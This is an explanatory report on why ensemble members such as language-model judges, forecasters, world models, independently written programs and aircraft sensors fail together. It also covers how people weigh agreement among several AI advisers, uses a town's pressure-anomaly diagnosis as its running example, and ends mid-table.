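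Similarity also affects systems in which one language model rates another's hypotheses. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, after the team controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent versus 41 percent). A separate rater, like the one in Volvo's workflow, can therefore add another shared error when it ranks the hypotheses.

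### Forecasts, estimates and legal questions

Similar patterns appear when models predict events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers had probably been in the training data. By the formula above, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

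The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how many misconceptions the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two forecasters that answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The models did share a bias toward overestimating the chance that events would happen. All three are several generations old.

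Numerical estimates allow a more direct test, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They split the error of answer $k$ to question $j$, measured in powers of ten, into three parts:

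$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's overall bias, $c_j$ is the further error that all its answers to question $j$ share, and $u_{jk}$ is the random variation of one answer. Averaging many answers from the same model reduces only the random variation.

For the typical model, the shared part $c_j$ accounted for 90.6 percent of the variance in error. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

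Mixing five models of similar accuracy worked better, reducing the error by 6.6 percent compared with averaging each model's own answers. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. After two rounds of debate, in which the models saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread within teams of five had shrunk by 93 percent, but the shared error had hardly changed. An operator who saw the final answers would have seen near-perfect agreement, even though the estimates were about as wrong as before.

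In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's shortfall to correlated errors. Unequal quality must also have contributed, because the weakest model scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as the best model's. The majority still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model to trust. All 15 models failed on five questions. One of these referred to a document the models had not received, so adding more models with the same inputs would not have helped.

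### Finding false agreement without labels

All these measurements require the right answers, which an operator does not have during an anomaly. Gorbett and colleagues looked for evidence of shared errors that doesn't require labels. They used 15 open-weight models and five datasets to study false agreement, in which two models both accept a false claim.

Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. For the town, a pair might be "a leak caused tonight's fall in pressure" and "something other than a leak caused it". The system presents each claim separately to two language-model analysts. An analyst that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, whatever the cause was. If both analysts accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The rate at which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is therefore a minimum for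 the rate of false agreement:

$$P(\text{both models accept both claims}) \le P(\text{both models accept the false claim})$$

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The false-agreement rate is 10 percent and the floor is 6 percent. The system can calculate the 6 percent without knowing any of the answers.

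The remaining four cases leave no joint contradiction. In some, both models may accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. These answers are consistent, and they would be correct if the other claim in the pair were the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the number of shared flips cannot be determined from any amount of unlabelled data without further assumptions. The only guaranteed upper limit on their rate is the rate at which the two models accept the same claim, since all those agreements could be false.

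The floor is also least informative for the most consistent models. The town's leak classifiers assign probabilities to "leak" and "no leak" that add up to 1. They can therefore never accept both claims at a threshold above 0.5, so their floor is zero no matter how often they are wrong together.

In the experiments, the models accepted too many claims in their text outputs, which inflated the floor. After the team corrected for this, the floor accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the outputs' false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, but the floor could establish this for only 2 to 11 percent.

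Gorbett and colleagues also tested probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. One type of probe reduced false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims. The improvement came almost entirely from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs.

Pairing models from different families had less effect than its popularity would suggest:

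| Type of probe | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean | False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic | False agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula for joint errors shows why. If two members each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, because both would accept 4 percent of false claims even if their errors were independent. If the member from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 23 percent, false agreement is 9.0 percent and half the gain is lost. In the experiments, two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Even without them, the gain was at most about one point. Individual pairs varied far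 more, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so measuring a particular pair is much more useful than checking who made the models.

Kohli's judges showed a similarly small family effect. Pairs from the same family had a mean error correlation about 0.05 higher than other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies.

A system can also rank the agreed answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on known cases of false agreement, and it reached a ROC-AUC of 82 on similar data but only about 65 on new datasets. A simpler score, which needs no labelled cases of false agreement, measures how close the less certain probe was to its decision threshold. It reached 71 or 77, depending on the type of probe. An operator with time for a few extra checks could start with the agreed diagnoses where one member was closest to its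 decision threshold.

### How far the results apply to anomalies

The formulas apply to any ensemble members whose answers are right or wrong. The measured values come mostly from language models answering questions, forecasting events or judging claims, and should not be applied directly to models of pipes and sensors. They are most relevant to ensembles of language-model analysts, although those analysts can also search logs and take measurements, which most of the studied models could not. The town's three models use different assumptions and may share fewer errors, but only records of past anomalies can establish that.

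*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual activity inside a language model. Scores from detectors that used the same internal activations had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, even though the detectors calculated them differently. Correlations between scores can be high even when the detectors are mostly right. Another type of detector, based on estimates of how much each internal component affects the output, sometimes worked where the first type failed, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance.

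*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) assumes that its networks' predictions are independent, but concedes that this is not strictly true because the networks all learn from the same data. In the mobile-network study described earlier, more than half of the altered records were missed by every model. This co-failure rate is very high, but most of the models individually missed most of the altered records, and such models will often miss the same record even if their errors are independent.

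*Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (2020) found that ensembles missed fewer early-stage faults than single classifiers did. It also counted the missed faults that the ensemble's uncertainty did not flag. This count is useful to a utility because nothing on the operator's screen would draw attention to those faults.

A utility that measures error correlation on its own records should calculate it separately for leaks, sensor faults and ordinary nights, because pooling them can inflate the correlation. Suppose one night in 100 has a leak, and two detectors never raise a false alarm but each independently misses half of the leaks. Their error correlation is zero across the nights with leaks but about 0.5 across all nights, because all their errors fall on the same 1 percent of nights. Pooling questions of mixed difficulty can have the same effect, though Kohli found that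 differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, accounted for a correlation of only about 0.06.

The utility should also compare the ensemble with its best member. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, recommends calibrating that member first, which means adjusting its scores so that they are accurate probabilities. Otherwise, the ensemble may get credit for an improvement that calibration alone would have produced. The study's own ensemble did not outperform its calibrated best member.

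A small record of past anomalies limits what any of these measurements can establish. If a utility knows the causes of 40 past anomalies and at least one ensemble member was right about each, the observed co-failure rate is zero, but the 95 percent interval still extends to almost 9 percent by the method Chen used for the 67 models.

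## Why members fail together and what makes them more independent

Members of an ensemble make the same mistake when something they have in common is wrong or missing. Each of these could mislead the town's models:

| What the members share | How it could cause a shared error in the town |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Every model receives the reading at A, and the sensor is stuck |
| Training data | Every record dates from before the utility rerouted a main |
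| Frozen representation | One pretrained network condenses the readings for every model and loses the detail that matters |
| Architecture | Every model smooths its estimates between neighbouring junctions |
| Specification | The engineers left closed valves off the list of causes |
| Difficult case | A small leak far from any sensor looks like ordinary demand |

Extra members help only if they do not share the source of the error.

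### Two stuck sensors at Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew had been checking the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner. The aircraft had three sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Its computers used the readings to prevent a stall. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving during the cruise and stayed in place for the rest of the flight.

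*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces the findings of the bureau's final report. Three days before the flight, someone had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at altitude. They stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal values for cruise, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

At Perpignan, the two stuck sensors made the stall protection inoperative even though sensor 3 still worked. A system that follows the majority will reject a working sensor when the other two are stuck at similar values. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes this happening on another Airbus, where the computers rejected the unit that supplied the third sensor's data because its values differed too much from the others.

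The crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to demonstrate that protection, and waited for it to engage while the speed fell to stall level. The stall warning did sound, and the investigators concluded from this that sensor 3 was working. Its reading could set off the warning even though it did not activate the protection. An ensemble can similarly preserve a correct minority answer by displaying it separately from the majority answer.

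The sensors were only one cause. The crew improvised the check at about 3,000 feet, although the manufacturer's manual specified 14,000. They lost control during the recovery, when full engine thrust pushed the nose up while the horizontal stabiliser was already in its full nose-up position.

### A slippery floor that the members did not notice

Members can also fail together when every sensor works. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions so that the robot can plan. In their simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block.

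The model, DINO-WM, has two parts. An encoder, trained beforehand on other images, converts each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent. A predictor estimates the next latent from the last three images and the robot's actions. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the predictor learns. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors with the same encoder and architecture on resampled recordings of the same task, and measured how far their predictions differed.

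They compared this disagreement with two kinds of error. For the physical error, they trained a separate probe to extract the block's position from a latent, then measured the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions. The other was the observed residual, the difference between the predicted latent $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the latent of the image that actually arrived:

$$r_{t+1} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert$$

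For each condition they ran 200 pairs of simulations, identical except that the physics changed partway through one of them. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run:

| Change | Physical error | Observed residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between robot and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

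On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding when it should have stopped. Prediction error almost tripled, yet the ensemble members agreed more closely. An alarm went off in only 2 percent of the slippery-floor runs, compared with 5 percent of unchanged runs.

The shove could not affect disagreement at first, because the members had not yet received an image of it. Two steps later, when their input included images of the displaced block, disagreement was 74 percent of its normal level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13 percent, more than any physical change did.

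Disagreement among members was useful as long as the physics stayed the same. It identified the worst quarter of one-step predictions with a ROC-AUC of 80. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by 15 steps ahead, when the model was using its own earlier predictions as input.

Khan and Šiljak explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs become unfamiliar, as with the new lighting, while in concept shift, the inputs look familiar but lead to different results, as on the slippery floor. Their ensemble responded to covariate shift but missed concept shift. In the town, a partly closed valve could cause concept shift if every pressure reading stayed in its usual range but the pressure at A responded differently when a pump started.

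### Testing what the predictors used

Khan and Šiljak first tested whether the frozen encoder had lost the evidence of a slippery floor or the predictors had received it and not used it. They trained a small classifier to recognise the slippery floor from three consecutive latents. It reached a ROC-AUC of 77, so the latents contained evidence of the change, although the classifier may have relied partly on the different path the block had taken. For the friction change and a sluggish robot arm, the scores were only 60 and 62, compared with 88 from the raw images. In those cases the encoder had lost much of the evidence, and no predictor that relied on the encoder could have recovered it.

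They then replaced the two earlier images in the predictors' inputs with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion, and kept the current image and the robot's actions. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels over the three images, so this should have made the predictions much worse. But the error of the original DINO-WM predictor fell by 2.5 percent, and the errors of the three new members rose by only 2 to 3 percent. Substituting earlier images from a different run raised the errors by 6 to 65 percent. The predictors therefore used the content of the earlier images but practically ignored the movement between them.

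This happened because the training data came from the normal floor, where the block moved only while the robot was touching it and the friction never varied. The current image and the next action were almost enough to predict what would happen, so training did little to make the predictors learn from the block's motion.

Khan and Šiljak doubt that more diverse members would help, because if every predictor ignores motion, none can distinguish a sliding block from a stationary one, whatever its starting weights. The argument is convincing for members that differ only in their starting weights or training samples, but weaker for members with different encoders, which the team did not test and proposes as a next step. A member that received the block's speed as an input could distinguish the two blocks.

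The three members were also trained for only about 5 percent of the original predictor's training steps, and their prediction errors were more than twice as large. Better training would change how much they disagreed, so the 2 percent alarm rate might not hold for a stronger ensemble. The ratios in the table are less sensitive to training, because each compares a run with an unchanged version of the same run, and results from every pair of members supported the same conclusions. The test with altered images also gave the same result on the fully trained original. All these results come from one world model and one simulated task, with no sensor noise.

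### Different weights, nearly the same function

Architecture can make members agree even if they start from different random weights. Vieira and colleagues found that the members of their graph network ensembles hardly disagreed, and tested whether the members had learned similar weights. They averaged the members' weights into a single network, which should have performed at least as well as one member if the weights were similar, but it generally did worse. The members had learned different weights that computed nearly the same function, a result the team calls epistemic collapse.

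On classification tasks, an ensemble of five graph networks gave the correct labels less than 1 percent more probability than a single network, compared with a gain of about 20 percent in earlier studies of image models. On tasks that predict a quantity, the gain was typically about 5 percent, and most of it came from averaging the predictions. When Vieira and colleagues kept the average prediction but took the uncertainty from one randomly chosen member, the score hardly changed on two of three datasets. Ensembles of ten gave virtually the same results as ensembles of five.

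A small experiment shows that architecture affects how much networks disagree. The networks learned to predict values along a line of 100 connected points, a few of which had known values. Ordinary networks, which ignored the connections, fitted the known points but disagreed widely at the points in between. Graph networks fitted the same known points but disagreed less, and the deeper ones barely disagreed.

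The ensemble helped most, with a gain of about 14 percent, on a dataset in which neighbouring points tend to differ, as expected if smoothing causes the members to agree. But smoothing is only part of the explanation, because the way an engineer generates the members also matters, even when the architecture stays the same. On the traffic-speed task, a graph network that samples many sets of weights around one solution scored 1.32, compared with 2.39 for the ensemble (lower is better).

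### Independent programmers with the same misunderstandings

Software engineers encountered shared errors long before modern machine learning. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that it was used mostly in safety-critical systems because of its cost. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again.

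*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

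The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same case is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)$$

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would imply about 127 cases in a million in which more than one program failed. There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

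Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them.

Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one of the programmers forgot one of these possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But programs that share a mistake do not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unreliable at limited precision. Each failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but two or more of them failed together in only eight cases.

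Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had caused them the most trouble. Testing may also remove individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings, so the faults that remain are more likely to be shared. Similarly, if engineers discard every model that does badly on past records, the remaining models may all fail on cases the records do not cover.

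The specification probably did not cause the failures here, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and the researchers had corrected them. But a flaw in a shared specification can affect every version. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two specifications independently and checked them against each other before anyone wrote the programs. The town's engineers could do the same with the list of causes that their models can report.

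The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming can be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, not that it never works. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in a million cases, independence implies that they fail together once in a trillion, and nobody could run enough tests to check that.

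### Giving members different evidence

The most direct remedy is to give members evidence from different sources. Extra copies of one sensor may not do this, because a single event can disable several of them, as the rinse did at Perpignan. After two angle-of-attack sensors became blocked on an A321, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued *AD 2015-0135R3*, a directive on replacing such sensors across the A320 family. Better sensors are less likely to fail, but identical ones are still vulnerable to the same events.

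A different kind of measurement offers more protection, especially if a physical law connects it to the suspect reading. On the Perpignan aircraft, for example, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The stuck sensors made the two figures diverge, and a display showed "CHECK GW", for gross weight. In Albright's extracts, the investigators state that the crew did not detect the message. The check revealed an inconsistency that the comparison of the three sensors had missed, but it did not affect the decision.

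This case shows that physics-based members need at least one input that the fault has not affected, although a single case does not show how often such members help. If both computers had calculated the weight from the stuck sensors, their figures could have agreed and still been wrong. In the town, a hydraulic model that relies on sensor A will reproduce that sensor's error. A water balance that compares the flow into the district with customers' metered use would avoid this error because it does not use the pressure reading.

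Evidence for using different training data is mixed. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on floors with varied friction would probably solve their problem, but only for friction, since the next change could involve something else that never varied in training. Separate training data did not help with the image explanations of Xu and colleagues. D-BAT and DivDis need unlabelled data that break the misleading pattern. Data from another town will therefore help only if they include situations missing from the first town's records, such as nights with a closed valve.

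### Choosing language models that work differently

A utility that uses language models as analysts usually cannot change how those models were trained, but it can choose which ones to combine. Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors only slightly. Tieman and Markou developed a measure, inferred generative-process diversity, that estimates how differently two models produce text.

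The measure relies on file compression. If two responses have similar wording and structure, a compressor can store them together in much less space than it needs to store them separately. The distance between two responses is

$$d = \frac{L_{\text{joined}} - L_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}}}$$

where $L_{\text{joined}}$ is the compressed length of the two responses joined together, and $L_{\text{short}}$ and $L_{\text{long}}$ are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed lengths. Suppose the responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6, and if they compress to 550, it is 0.3.

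This distance also depends on the length of a response and the characters it contains. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes within each response, recalculated the distance, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance did not predict. This adjustment was essential because greater unadjusted distance was weakly associated with more shared errors, not fewer.

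Researchers collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models with higher generative-process diversity chose the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their responses. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216, but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. The correlation shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers used two stronger measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for generative-process diversity.

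The team then ranked all 501,942 possible ensembles of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with others of similar accuracy:

| Majority vote, per 100 questions | Most diverse ensembles | Similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |

The remaining questions had no majority answer, so choosing models by diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. When the rule required four of the five models to agree, the diverse ensembles abstained more often but were no more accurate when they did answer.

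The method needs no labelled anomalies, which suits a utility with few past cases. But the benchmarks had short, fixed answers, and the team has not tested whether the measure works for agents that search logs and use tools. The method also cannot make up for evidence that every analyst lacks.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

A residual check compares a prediction with the later observation, so it can expose an error even when every member makes the same one. In the robot study, the residual rose to 2.08 times its normal level on the slippery floor, while disagreement among the members fell. After the shove, an alarm based on the residual went off in 85 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for an alarm based on disagreement. Both had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

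The drawback is that a residual is available only after the event. Khan and Šiljak point out that a robot needs a warning while it is still comparing possible actions, before there is anything to observe. The town's operator has a similar problem. The original alarm came from a residual, the difference between the measured and forecast pressure at A, but no residual can show whether there is a leak under the road until someone tests that hypothesis.

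Before taking a costly action, an operator can get a useful residual from a small, reversible one. The operator could raise the pump pressure slightly for ten minutes and compare the response at A with each model's prediction. A stuck sensor would not register the change. If none of the predictions matched the reading, the operator would have reason to look for a cause outside the list, even if all the models had agreed.

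The observation can also be wrong. On the Perpignan flight, the stuck angle-of-attack sensors gave plausible readings during the cruise, so comparing them with the expected values would have revealed little. But the angle should have changed as the aircraft slowed from almost 300 knots to 136 over about 11 minutes before the low-speed check. A model that predicted the angle from the speed, weight and flap setting could have shown during that time that the sensors were stuck, before the crew relied on the protection.

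## How people decide when shown several explanations

The town's operator may see three hypotheses, know which models support each one, and still send a crew to dig in the wrong place. People can misuse a system's advice in two ways. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. If a system is right in a share $a$ of cases and the person chooses between two answers, the person's accuracy is

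$$a(1-U) + (1-a)(1-O)$$

where $O$ is the share of wrong recommendations the person accepts and $U$ is the share of right ones the person rejects. A display that makes people more sceptical of all advice lowers $O$ but raises $U$, so their accuracy can rise or fall.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use advice from several models at once. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each 50 cases of one task. Some predicted from a short profile whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each case, participants answered, read the models' predictions and explanations, and answered again.

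The advisers were decision trees from a Rashomon set, each right on 35 of the 50 cases. A language model turned each tree's three strongest SHAP attributions into a short explanation. In the main experiment, 260 of the participants had one, three or five advisers. Because the advisers were all equally accurate, a larger panel gave participants more views but not better individual advisers.

Participants' first answers were right 64 percent of the time on average. In the income task, their final answers were right 70.6 percent of the time with one adviser, about the same as the tree's own accuracy, and 73.7 percent with three. Five advisers gave no significant gain over one. In the dating task, participants were also more accurate with three advisers than with one, and the gain with five fell just short of significance. In the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference.

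If their errors were independent, a majority of three such trees would be right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of five would be right 84 percent of the time. But the trees were all trained on the same 500 records, so their errors were probably correlated and the extra votes probably added less accuracy. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to show that five advisers are worse than three.

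### What a single dissenter changes

The pattern of agreement affected people more than the size of the panel. The table shows what participants with three advisers did when their own first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Adopted a correct majority answer: unanimous panel | Adopted a correct majority answer: one dissenter | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: one dissenter |
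|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people who had started with the right answer kept it about 20 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60 percent of the time when one adviser agreed with them. But a dissenting adviser also made people less willing to accept the majority's answer when it was right.

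Part of this difference may come from the cases themselves. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign cases at random to unanimous and divided panels, and a profile that all three trees get wrong may also be more likely to mislead a person who reads their explanations.

With five advisers, people's answers improved in all three tasks when the panel split four to one, but did not improve significantly in any task when it split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and hesitation. If the trees erred independently, a three-to-two majority would be right 70 percent of the time, exactly as often as a two-to-one majority. People's answers nevertheless improved after a two-to-one split, which gives this explanation some support. However, participants with five advisers did not rate the advice as significantly more confusing overall than participants with one did.

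Unanimity also made people more confident. In the income task with three advisers, average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the advisers agreed, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when they did not.

Participants sometimes followed the majority because they reasonably treated it as evidence, and sometimes out of conformity, changing their answer just to match the group's. One participant wrote, "I felt I had to go along." In a second experiment with 88 new participants, giving three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

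When the trees in this experiment all agreed, they were usually right, so following them often helped. The danger for the town is that the models might all agree because they share an error. The operator might correctly suspect a closed valve but drop the idea after seeing three models agree on a leak.

### Earlier experiments with a second opinion

Two earlier studies found that a dissenting opinion reduces over-reliance. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone saw the predictions of one model, which was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. One group saw only the predictions, and a second also saw the words that supported each one. A third group saw all of this plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The last group saw the first model's evidence both for and against each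 prediction.

People who saw the second model's explanation accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw one supporting explanation, with no significant loss of accuracy. They also accepted fewer than people who saw evidence for and against from a single model, so contrary evidence seems to have had more effect when a separate model backed it. But Reingold and colleagues chose only reviews where the two models disagreed, so the study could not test what happens when both models are wrong.

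*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged, with an AI's recommendations, whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw another person's judgement of each review. This reduced over-reliance on the AI and increased under-reliance, with no significant change in accuracy.

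The formula at the start of this section shows why the two effects can cancel out. When the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. If the AI is right in 75 of 100 cases, people would avoid about 3 errors and make about 4.6 new ones. At these rates, a second opinion helps only if the AI is right less than about 66 percent of the time.

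A second experiment, with 516 participants, presented the same human judgements to some people as the output of another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference. In the third experiment, with 336 participants, some people could request a second opinion, but only about a third of them did. Among the 31 who did so when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent among matched participants who had no such option, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. The result is promising, but people chose whether to ask, and the matching may have missed differences between the groups.

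Participants in the first experiment spent a median of 176 seconds on the whole task, which is too little time to properly read 20 reviews of 280 to 300 words each. Many participants must have used the agreement between the two opinions as a shortcut, as Lu and colleagues suspect, so the results may not apply to an operator who examines the evidence.

In 2026, Tsuchiya and Baba found that the effect of dissent depends on how the panel divides. Improvement was still possible when one of three members dissented, but a near-even split among five brought none. Another 2026 experiment suggests that showing people disagreement may not make them more careful.

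### Agreement that carries no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model had assessed each car three times, once from photographs, once from technical details and once from both. Everyone saw the assessment based on both, and half also saw the other two. This resembles an ensemble whose members receive different inputs, although all three assessments came from one model.

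The team chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75 percent of the time both when the photographs and details led to the same answer and when they did not. Agreement between them therefore gave no information about whether the advice was correct. Participants were still influenced by it:

| What participants did | Combined assessment only | All three assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
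| Rejected wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Seeing the separate assessments made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but only for cars on which the two assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, showing the conflict did not change people's decisions. This may be because the combined assessment had already resolved the conflict, and one of the two separate assessments always supported the combined one.

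Written explanations raised accuracy slightly, mainly because people accepted more of the correct advice. But even the group that saw all the assessments and explanations was right only 66.9 percent of the time, less often than if its members had accepted every recommendation.

In most real ensembles, agreement between models carries some information, so it is sensible to use it. The experiment shows that people may give agreement weight even when it carries none. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, and then explaining why they conflict and what this means for the system's reliability. For the town, the explanation of the conflict might be "the hydraulic model assumes that sensor A works, and the sensor model does not".

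### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

In all these experiments, people received at least one recommended answer. Miller's (2023) *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* proposes leaving the recommendation out. Instead, the person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. Miller calls this approach evaluative AI or hypothesis-driven decision support. The system can also narrow a long list of hypotheses. In one example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible conditions. For one type of cancer, it lists bleeding and scarring as evidence in favour, and itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against.

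Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that conventional explanations mostly justify that answer. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A decision-support system could help an operator who already suspects a leak to find the readings that a leak would not explain.

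Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version using the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and a reading $x$, this is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose that high flow at the town's inlet has a probability of 0.9 if there is a leak or unusual demand, and 0.1 if the sensor is faulty, and that the three causes are equally likely before the reading. With natural logarithms, a high reading has a weight of about +0.59 for a leak, +0.59 for unusual demand and −2.20 for a faulty sensor. The operator can see from the equal weights that this reading does not distinguish a leak from unusual demand.

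The team gave 302 people the details of 12 houses and asked whether each house's price was low, medium or high. The model was right on half of the houses. One group saw its recommendation and the supporting evidence, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges with no recommendation.

| Result | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence for every price range |
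|---|---|---|---|
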